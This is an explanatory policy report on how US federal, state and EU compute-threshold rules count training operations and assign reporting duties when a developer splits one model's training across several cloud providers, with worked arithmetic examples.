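# Compute reporting duties when one developer's training is split across several cloud providers

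## Training thresholds and rented computing power

A compute threshold is the number of calculations above which whoever trains an AI model (the developer) has a legal duty, usually to report to a government. American rules and proposals have mostly used 10^26 calculations, and the European Union uses 10^25. Developers of models this large rent much of their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several. In divided training, where one model is trained on machines from more than one cloud provider, each provider knows its own share of the calculations, but only the developer knows the total. EU law uses the word "provider" for the developer of a model, not the cloud company.

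### What the thresholds count

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, mostly words or parts of words, and runs software that adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token a little better. All of this comes down to additions and multiplications. A single addition or multiplication is an operation, which legal texts often write as "FLOP". A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

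operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. So a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 10^26 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those go into the formula.

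Training thresholds appeal to lawmakers largely because they can be applied before training starts. A developer has to settle the size of the model and the amount of text in advance, if only to know how many chips to book, so it can estimate roughly how many operations the training will take. Nobody can test the model's abilities at that stage. The number of operations also tracks ability to some extent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more computing power. Large-scale training is also detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they are much easier to copy and share.

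Training compute remains a proxy for the risks that worry lawmakers, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge some of its weaknesses. Some narrow models might be dangerous even if trained with very little compute. Algorithms also improve, so 10^26 operations produce a more capable model today than they would have a few years ago, and a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover a different class of model.

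### From operations to chip-hours

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent their hardware because data centres cost so much up front and large ones are so much more economical. Under this arrangement, known in US texts as "infrastructure as a service", the customer uses the provider's machines and the network that joins them, and installs its own software and data. The provider supplies the building, power and repairs. It bills for chips and time rather than operations, so the natural billing unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip rented for one hour.

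One line of arithmetic connects the two units:

operations = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak speed used × time

NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Chips in a training run spend a good part of their time waiting for data, from memory or from each other, so this estimate assumes the developer gets 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run of 10^25 operations takes a tenth of that time.

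The assumption that chips run at 40% of their peak speed is the uncertain part of this estimate. At 30% the same training takes 93 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. A provider that has billed a customer for 60 million chip-hours therefore cannot tell from the bill alone whether the customer has passed 10^26 operations, because that depends on whether the chips averaged more than 46% of their peak speed. Peak speed also varies. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, and the H100 itself runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Customers also pay for chips that they reserved but left idle. Heim and colleagues nonetheless think that providers already hold enough billing and technical data to estimate how much computing a job used and whether the job was training.

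The company that bills a developer for computing power doesn't always own the chips. A reseller rents computing power from a cloud provider and re-rents it to others, and very large companies do something similar. Microsoft, for example, told investors in late October 2026 that some of the chip capacity it rents from third parties was arriving late, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

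### The stages of training

The formula above describes pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems such as coding tasks or mathematics questions. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Much of the computation in this stage goes into producing the attempts.

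Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is text for training the next model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, because the model's parameters are not adjusted afterwards. If a model with 1 trillion parameters generated 17 trillion tokens, that would take about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, more than the European threshold and about a third of the usual American one. Each rule's definition of cumulative compute, the total counted towards one model, determines whether those operations count towards the new model.

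The stages of training differ in how much the chips must communicate. In ordinary pre-training, all the chips work on one copy of the parameters, or on several copies that they keep identical, and they exchange corrections after every small batch of text, which creates heavy, constant traffic. Sastry and colleagues note that developers' clusters typically sit together in large data centres to limit the cost of communication. Reinforcement learning requires less communication, because the machines that produce attempts need the latest parameters only from time to time and send back text and scores, which are much smaller. Generating synthetic data requires even less, since the output is a file that the developer can move anywhere. A developer can therefore have ordinary engineering reasons to place different stages with different cloud providers, but splitting a single pre-training run between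 providers is much harder.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic came to rent from several providers

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to train and run all its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Demand outgrew this arrangement, and in February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the release of its GPT-4.5 model because it had "run out of GPUs", the most common kind of AI chip. Microsoft had lost its exclusivity that January, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just signed a bumper $38bn cloud contract with AWS*, and a new contract later in the year left OpenAI free to buy computing power from any provider. By then OpenAI had already signed with Oracle, Google and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and the following week it added Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026,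 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a strategic partnership with Amazon and a $50 billion investment from the company. The newest supplier is a smaller company, TensorWave, which has agreed to provide six years of capacity on AMD chips, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

Anthropic had ties to Amazon and Google in 2023. In April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity "to train and run Claude", its family of models. The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced several gigawatts of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, starting in 2027. Its prospectus for a share sale, first published in October and amended twice since, gave firmer numbers. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that its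 deal with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is much easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

OpenAI files no public accounts, so outsiders estimate the size of its contracts from announcements and supplier disclosures. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $248 billion in Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum commitment leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The investor Tunguz estimates OpenAI's commitment to CoreWeave by adding up three successive contracts.

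| Developer | Supplier | Commitment | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029, unless cancelled | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
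| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | | ITPro |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | | ITPro |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion, by subtraction | | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | through 2029 | Tunguz |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | six years | Dina |

The table omits a good deal of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which total $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment and are mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Some of what it omits is for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It isn't obvious that anyone in that arrangement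 is a cloud provider in the usual sense. Anthropic also rents short-term capacity, $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so its set of suppliers can change faster than the long contracts suggest.

It is hard for outsiders to compile even a complete list of a developer's providers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts and counted 18 relationships. Anthropic and the other company named each other in only four of them. Akamai, a network and cloud company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

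### Several suppliers, or one model across several?

None of these contracts shows that OpenAI or Anthropic splits the training of a single model across providers. A developer could rent from five companies and still train each model entirely at one of them, using the other four for experiments and for serving customers. ABI Research's *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* describes one OpenAI commitment as 3 gigawatts for running models and 2 for training them. By contrast, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. But research and development includes many experiments and abandoned attempts as well as the training of the models that Anthropic releases.

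Public evidence on whether developers split a single model's training across clouds is limited and indirect, and most of it concerns Anthropic. Anthropic writes that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and matches workloads to the chips that suit them. It also calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", which suggests that some training happens elsewhere. Forlini adds that the prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which workloads go to which chips across the clouds. These descriptions do not establish whether Anthropic trains one Claude model at Amazon and the next at Google, or pre-trains a model on one cloud and does its reinforcement learning on another.

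Some evidence points to training at a single site instead, though it comes from a developer that owns its machines. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), says that the company was training its Grok 5 model at one site, Colossus II, in May 2026, and that Anthropic rents capacity there and at its sister site, Colossus. Pre-training would be expected to stay at one site because the chips exchange data constantly. Splitting it across clouds is even harder when they use different makes of chip, each with its own low-level software. If developers do split training across providers, they seem more likely to divide it by stage.

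Splitting a model's training could hide it from every provider only if the total computation is within a few multiples of the threshold. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with 9 × 10^25 at one provider and 6 × 10^25 at another. On the figures used earlier, the two providers bill about 62 million and 42 million chip-hours, and neither share reaches the 10^26 threshold, although the model is well past it. With a much bigger model, one share may pass the threshold by itself. Anthropic says that it uses over one million Trainium2 chips at Amazon to train and serve Claude. If a million of them were used only for training, at 40% of their peak, they would perform 10^26 operations in under a week. The European threshold is ten times lower, so the models that a split could hide there are smaller.

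Can a single cloud provider tell from its own machines and bills that a customer is training a large model? If the law already requires the developer, who knows the total computing power used, to report it, does it matter whether the provider can tell?

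## What counts as one training run

A model's legal compute total depends on which operations the law adds together. The total excludes some work the developer pays for, such as testing the finished model, and under the European rules it can include work done by another company. Some rules set the threshold for a model and count everything that went into training it, while others set it for a training run, which might mean only one stage.

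A computing operation counts the same whichever company's chips perform it. The exception was an interim American definition for cloud providers, which covered only models trained within a single data centre.

### American rules and proposals

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the 10^26 threshold. It required developers to report on any model trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations" (arithmetic on whole numbers or numbers with a fractional part). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not list which stages of training counted. Because the threshold applied to the model, the natural reading is that pre-training and reinforcement learning both counted. It is less certain whether generating synthetic data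 counted, since generating text is not itself training.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers should report some training by foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines a training run as any way in which a model uses computing power to learn from data, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The Bureau left the reporting threshold to later "technical conditions", and suggested that these might be based on the compute used to pre-train the model. Providers would then have reported the estimated operations for the whole training run, but the test for whether they had to report could have ignored everything after pre-training. Such a test would have missed little in early 2024,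 when later stages were a small part of most models' training, but it would miss more now.

The Bureau's second proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024) that September, dealt with developers. It kept the broad definition of a training run and gave as examples unsupervised learning during pre-training and, during fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. AI chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, called a multiply-accumulate, and the Bureau counted each of these steps as two operations. A developer that counted them as one would report 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.5 × 10^26.

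The bigger ambiguity left in the September proposal is whether a model's training stages count as one run or several. The threshold applied to "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and the proposal defined a run as "any process" by which a model learns. Pre-training and reinforcement learning each fit that definition, and so do the two together. If each stage is a separate run, a developer could use more than 10^26 operations on a model without conducting a reportable run. Adding the stages together seems the better reading, though the wording doesn't require it. The Bureau wanted to know which powerful models companies were building, and the executive order behind the proposal set its threshold per model.

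California's SB 53 requires computing from separate training stages to be added together. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a quantity that "shall include" computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing for modifications made after the model's release therefore also counts toward the total.

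Lawmakers elsewhere have copied this sentence closely. It appears in the Illinois General Assembly's bill text, and *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins) describes the same way of counting in the final act. New York's RAISE Act also counts the original run and what follows, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A federal bill of July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), replaces "material" modifications with "substantial" ones.

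California's sentence does not mention synthetic data. "Shall include" often introduces a minimum rather than a complete list, so a regulator could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic data belongs in the total. A developer could reply that the older European law mentions synthetic data and that California's legislators chose not to. The developer's argument looks somewhat stronger, but the text does not rule out the regulator's.

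### The European count

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. A recital in the act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. In much more detailed guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says that, as a general rule, developers should count all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

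Developers must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including those used for text they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Strict selection can therefore make data generation a large part of the total. If the generating model is the same size as the new one and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token in the final training set takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce (ten tokens at 2 each) and only 6 to train on. The same reasoning seems to cover a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, including the many from which it learns nothing.

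Developers sometimes average the parameters of several trained models, or start a new model from the parameters of an old one. The Commission counts the computation used to produce all the parameters they reuse. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the European threshold, but a model made by averaging them has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it.

Other work stays out of the European total:

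- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text
- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- training helper models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's output
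- experiments that leave behind only lessons for the researchers
- recomputation, where the chips work out an intermediate result a second time to avoid storing it.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving recomputation out of the compute total, along with any version or branch of a model that the developer discarded. It reasons that training compute is a proxy for a model's ability, and a discarded branch adds nothing to the finished model. That is fair as a way to measure the model, but it makes the total harder for an outsider to check, because somebody has to decide which of the developer's jobs contributed to the model and which were only research, and the developer has nearly all the evidence.

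There is also a practical argument against counting synthetic data. A developer may generate a large collection of text, use a fraction of it, and use that fraction in several models. It then has to decide which operations belong to which model. This problem doesn't arise in the Commission's example of 100 samples because they all served one purpose.

The Commission accepts two methods of estimating training compute, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chips, speed and time. The second method gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations for a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at an assumed 50% of their peak speed. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer estimates each period separately and adds the results. It can do the same across cloud providers, as long as it knows which chips it had at each one and how busy they were. Operations on 8-bit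 and 16-bit numbers count equally.

Neither method gives an exact answer. The Commission asks only for an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could have taken a little over 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rougher version of the hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores the time chips spend waiting. If the chips average 40% of peak speed, the result is two and a half times the true total. The Forum suggests using this version as a first screening, which seems right, since it's more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a large model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that complex model designs cause further problems for both methods and that standard methods are needed.

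### Three ways to divide the work

A developer can divide a model's training between cloud providers by stage, by site or by function, and the counting rules handle these differently.

A developer that divides training by stage might pre-train a model at one provider, then copy the parameters as a file to another provider for reinforcement learning. Under rules that apply to a model's total compute, the two stages are added together. Under a rule that applies to each training run, whether they are added together depends on how the ambiguity in the September 2024 proposal is resolved.

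When training is divided by site, two providers' machines work on the same stage at the same time and keep exchanging corrections. This is the hardest of the three divisions to engineer because the chips exchange so much data. It is also the easiest to classify legally, because the model goes through a single learning process and even the narrowest definition of a training run therefore covers both sites.

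The third possibility is to give a supplier one supporting function, such as generating data, scoring attempts or testing, but that function may not count. In Europe, generating private data counts, but testing doesn't, and neither does training a reward model. The Commission doesn't list the operations a reward model uses to score attempts, though its general rule about contributing to capabilities seems to include them. In the United States, a supplier that only generates data may be doing nothing that legally counts as training.

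Dividing training by function can leave a developer unsure of its own compute total. If it buys non-public synthetic text from a data company instead of renting chips to generate it, the Commission's rule counts the operations used to generate that text, including discarded samples. The developer knows how many tokens it received, but it may not know how large the generating model was or how much text the seller discarded, and would have to ask or guess.

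### One model at three providers

Suppose a developer uses three cloud providers for one new model. It pre-trains the model at provider A with 8 × 10^25 operations, then does reinforcement learning at provider B with 5 × 10^25. Before either stage, it used provider C to generate private synthetic data for pre-training. This took 2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a model with 1 trillion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens. The three shares total 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

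| Rule | Threshold | Operations counted | Does the total cross it? | Does one share cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26, or 1.5 × 10^26 with synthetic data | Yes | No |
| January 2024 proposal, if the Bureau had chosen 10^26 and pre-training only | 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | No | No |
| September 2024 proposal, stages added together | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
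| September 2024 proposal, each stage a separate run | 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 | No | No |
| California, Illinois and New York laws | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26, or 1.5 × 10^26 with synthetic data | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, all three |

The model passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations only when the three providers' shares are added together, so no provider could tell from its own share that the model is reportable. The model would also fall below the threshold if only pre-training were counted. In Europe, the total is 15 times the threshold, and even the smallest share is twice the threshold. C's share is unusual because C's machines did no training. Their operations count only because the developer later trained a model on their output, possibly somewhere else and months afterwards.

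Counting the synthetic data doesn't change the outcome here, since A and B together already pass 10^26. It would if the numbers were slightly smaller. For example, if pre-training took 6 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning 3 × 10^25 and synthetic data the same 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 with the data and 9 × 10^25 without it. The developer in California would then need an answer to the question about "shall include".

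### Later training, distillation and abandoned runs

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then eight months later gives it another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning at a different provider. Under California's law, the total is now 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. The September 2024 proposal would be harder to apply, because two jobs eight months apart would not ordinarily be called one run.

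The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as development of the same model, whether before or after release. The recital, however, refers to activities "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count stops at release. The Commission expects developers below the threshold to keep tracking their total compute throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations that later receives another 2 × 10^24 would therefore cross the European threshold after its release.

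The same operations can count towards several models. If a developer makes three models by further training one pre-trained base, the base's operations belong in all three totals. Adding up the declared totals would therefore give more computation than the developer used. To limit the paperwork, the Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months.

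If a different company does the later training, another European test applies. That company takes on the duties of a model's developer once its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to a chart by the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). If the original training used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the second company could add 4 × 10^25, four times the threshold for a new model, and still be below the one-third limit of 5 × 10^25. California instead defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, which appears to exempt a company that makes small changes to somebody else's very large model.

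**A second model distilled from the first.** Suppose the developer now wants a cheaper model. It uses the large model to generate 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and uses them in training a new model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24. The European total for the small model is 1.2 × 10^25. This excludes the 1.5 × 10^26 operations that went into the parent but includes those used to generate the private text, which take the small model over the threshold. In California, the small model is at about a tenth of the threshold, with or without the text. Distillation does not modify the parent's parameters, so it's hard to see the parent as the "preceding foundation model" in California's sentence.

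The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments seem to have removed this clause, since the definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* is based on the threshold of 10^26 operations. One reason to cover distilled models is that they can have much of the original model's ability for a small fraction of the computation, so training compute is an especially poor guide to what they can do.

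The Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether a distilled model is a new model. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the line between one model and the next, and they treat whatever a developer builds downstream of its main pre-training run as the same model. On that view, a distilled model might be the same model as its parent and share its status. The annex on counting doesn't settle this, because it leaves out the parent's training either way.

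**Abandoned runs.** Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on pre-training at provider A, abandons the attempt, and starts from scratch with a run of 8 × 10^25. The Commission does not count the first attempt if the developer keeps only what its staff learned from it, and the Frontier Model Forum's principle about discarded versions suggests the same treatment. If the developer instead restarts from parameters saved partway through the first attempt, the operations up to that point count, because the finished model contains their results.

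A reporting rule can cover a training run that the developer later abandons. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, and the September 2024 proposal covered planned runs as well as actual ones. A developer that planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 4 × 10^25 would have been covered by both when it started.

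Provider A has billed for 1.2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training, which is more than the American threshold, but the finished model's legal count for that stage is 8 × 10^25. A's figure therefore overstates the pre-training count. It is still too low for the whole model because it omits the reinforcement learning at B and the data from C.

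## What developers must report in the United States

No federal rule in force in December 2026 requires a developer to tell the government that it is training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 imposed such a requirement for about a year. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same threshold, but only to decide which companies must publish safety documents and report serious incidents.

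### The duty in the 2023 order

Section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer can't test an untrained model against that description, so the order also set a simpler threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

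Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- **Training.** They had to report any current or planned work on training such a model, including how they protected the process physically and against hackers.
- **Weights.** This is the order's word for a model's parameters. Companies had to say who owned them, who possessed them and how they were kept safe.
- **Test results.** Companies had to report how the model did in red-teaming and what they had done to make it safer. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, this included any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

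This duty falls on the company developing the model, regardless of whose machines it uses, and the threshold counts the operations used to train the model. The words "single datacenter" appear only in the order's tests for large computing clusters and for reports by cloud providers. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations at one cloud provider and 5 × 10^25 at another had the same duty as one that used all 1.3 × 10^26 in its own building.

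The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. One section lets the President demand information from "any person", inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is needed to administer the act or to study what American industry can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, exercises this power on the President's behalf. The bureau later justified using it for AI in the Federal Register, on the grounds that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know, it said, who was developing the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

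Because the act's power to collect information covers "any person", the Bureau could in principle have checked a developer's answers about divided training against its cloud providers' bills. The public would have seen much less, because the act forbids publishing confidential business information collected this way unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

### From a survey to quarterly notices

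The Bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. This approach depends on the Bureau knowing which companies to ask. That was probably not hard in early 2024, when few companies could afford such a model. A survey also goes out of date as soon as a company changes its plans.

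The September 2024 proposal would have fixed both problems by requiring companies to report every quarter without being asked. A company would have had to email the Bureau by the middle of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Companies that had answered the survey would have had to report only what had changed since.

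Suppose a developer had planned the three-provider model from the previous section under this rule, with pre-training at provider A starting in August and reinforcement learning at provider B starting in December. If the Bureau had added the stages together, they would have counted as a single run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, beginning within six months of the April notice. The developer would have had to email that notice to the Bureau by April 15. If the Bureau had sent questions on May 1, the answers would have been due by May 31, two months before pre-training began.

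Developers would not always have had to give six months' warning. A developer that decided on a run in late April and started it in May would not have had to file a notice until July 15, when the run might have been nearly over (10^26 operations take about a month on 100,000 H100s). Developers that buy a lot of short-term capacity can plausibly change their plans that fast.

A company that had reported a run would have had to tell the Bureau in each of the next seven quarters about any new activity, or confirm that there was none. This seems sensible, because a missing report could otherwise mean either that the company had stopped or that it had forgotten to report.

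The proposal covered only "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American company training a model in Norway would have had to report, but a French company renting machines in Virginia would not if no American subsidiary or staff were involved. The Bureau's earlier proposal for cloud providers dealt with foreign customers, so together the two would have covered both groups. For American developers, the government would have relied on what the developers themselves reported.

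The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, which included one for computing clusters. It could not rule out zero because "all or virtually all models in use" at the time had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for training. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, which is little for a company that can afford to train a model of this size.

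### Would developers have had to name their cloud providers?

Neither the order nor the proposal explicitly requires developers to name their suppliers or report how a model's operations were divided between them. The quarterly email only had to identify the planned activity, so a developer could have complied with the wording of that requirement without mentioning a cloud provider.

The developer would have found it harder to avoid mentioning the split in the answers that followed. A developer that rents its machines also relies on its cloud provider for locks, guards and much of the network security, so it would have had to describe arrangements at two companies to explain the physical protection of a run split between A and B. The order also distinguishes owning the weights from possessing them. The developer owns the weights, but a copy sits on A's machines during pre-training and on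 B's during reinforcement learning. The developer might have argued that it alone possessed the file because no one else could read it, but I expect most regulators would want to know where the copies were.

Provider C would have been the easiest to leave out because it only generated synthetic data and never held a copy of the new model. However, generating a model's training data is arguably an activity "related to" developing it.

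The Bureau could also have asked developers to name their cloud providers. Under the proposal, its questions had to address the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them, and most of its surveys of other industries include questions about supply chains. Developers would have had to name their providers only if asked, and to report each provider's share of the operations only if the Bureau asked for that too.

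### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from developers and the interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

The Bureau had not finalized its September 2024 proposal by then, so the quarterly notices never began. It is unclear whether the Bureau ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding and the order behind it is no longer in force.

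A president can't revoke the Defense Production Act, though Congress has to renew much of it periodically. As long as the Act's powers to collect information remain in force, a future administration could send developers another survey without a new law, and could include a question about cloud providers.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and also takes effect in January 2027. Its audits start a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

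Each law has two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is, roughly, anyone who trains a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have many more duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
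| Notice of a training run | None | None | None |
| Registration of the company | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Published report on a new model | All frontier developers, by release | All frontier developers, by release | All frontier developers, by release |
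| Incident reports to the state | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, every year from 2028 |

Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how many operations a model took. In California, for instance, a developer's report on a new model must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. A developer has to calculate its training compute to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to disclose the figure. If it forgets the operations at one of its cloud providers,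 or decides that synthetic data doesn't count, and so calculates 9 × 10^25, it files nothing and the state has no figure to check.

The safety framework is a general document about how the developer handles catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must cover the security of unreleased weights, which is relevant to a developer that copies them between cloud providers. But the developer doesn't have to say which companies hold the weights, and it may redact trade secrets.

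Incident reports come even later, and training that goes smoothly doesn't require one. They cover events such as a death after someone steals a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

California requires one kind of report that could reveal a model before its release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. A developer using a fully trained model in its own research might therefore mention it months before the public hears of it. However, the duty covers only summaries of these assessments and doesn't require developers to report operations or cloud providers.

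**Registration.** New York has the closest thing to an advance notice requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement describes the company (its names, addresses, main owners and contacts), so one filing covers every model the company trains in the next two years, unless that information changes. Moving a training run from Amazon to Google would not change any of it.

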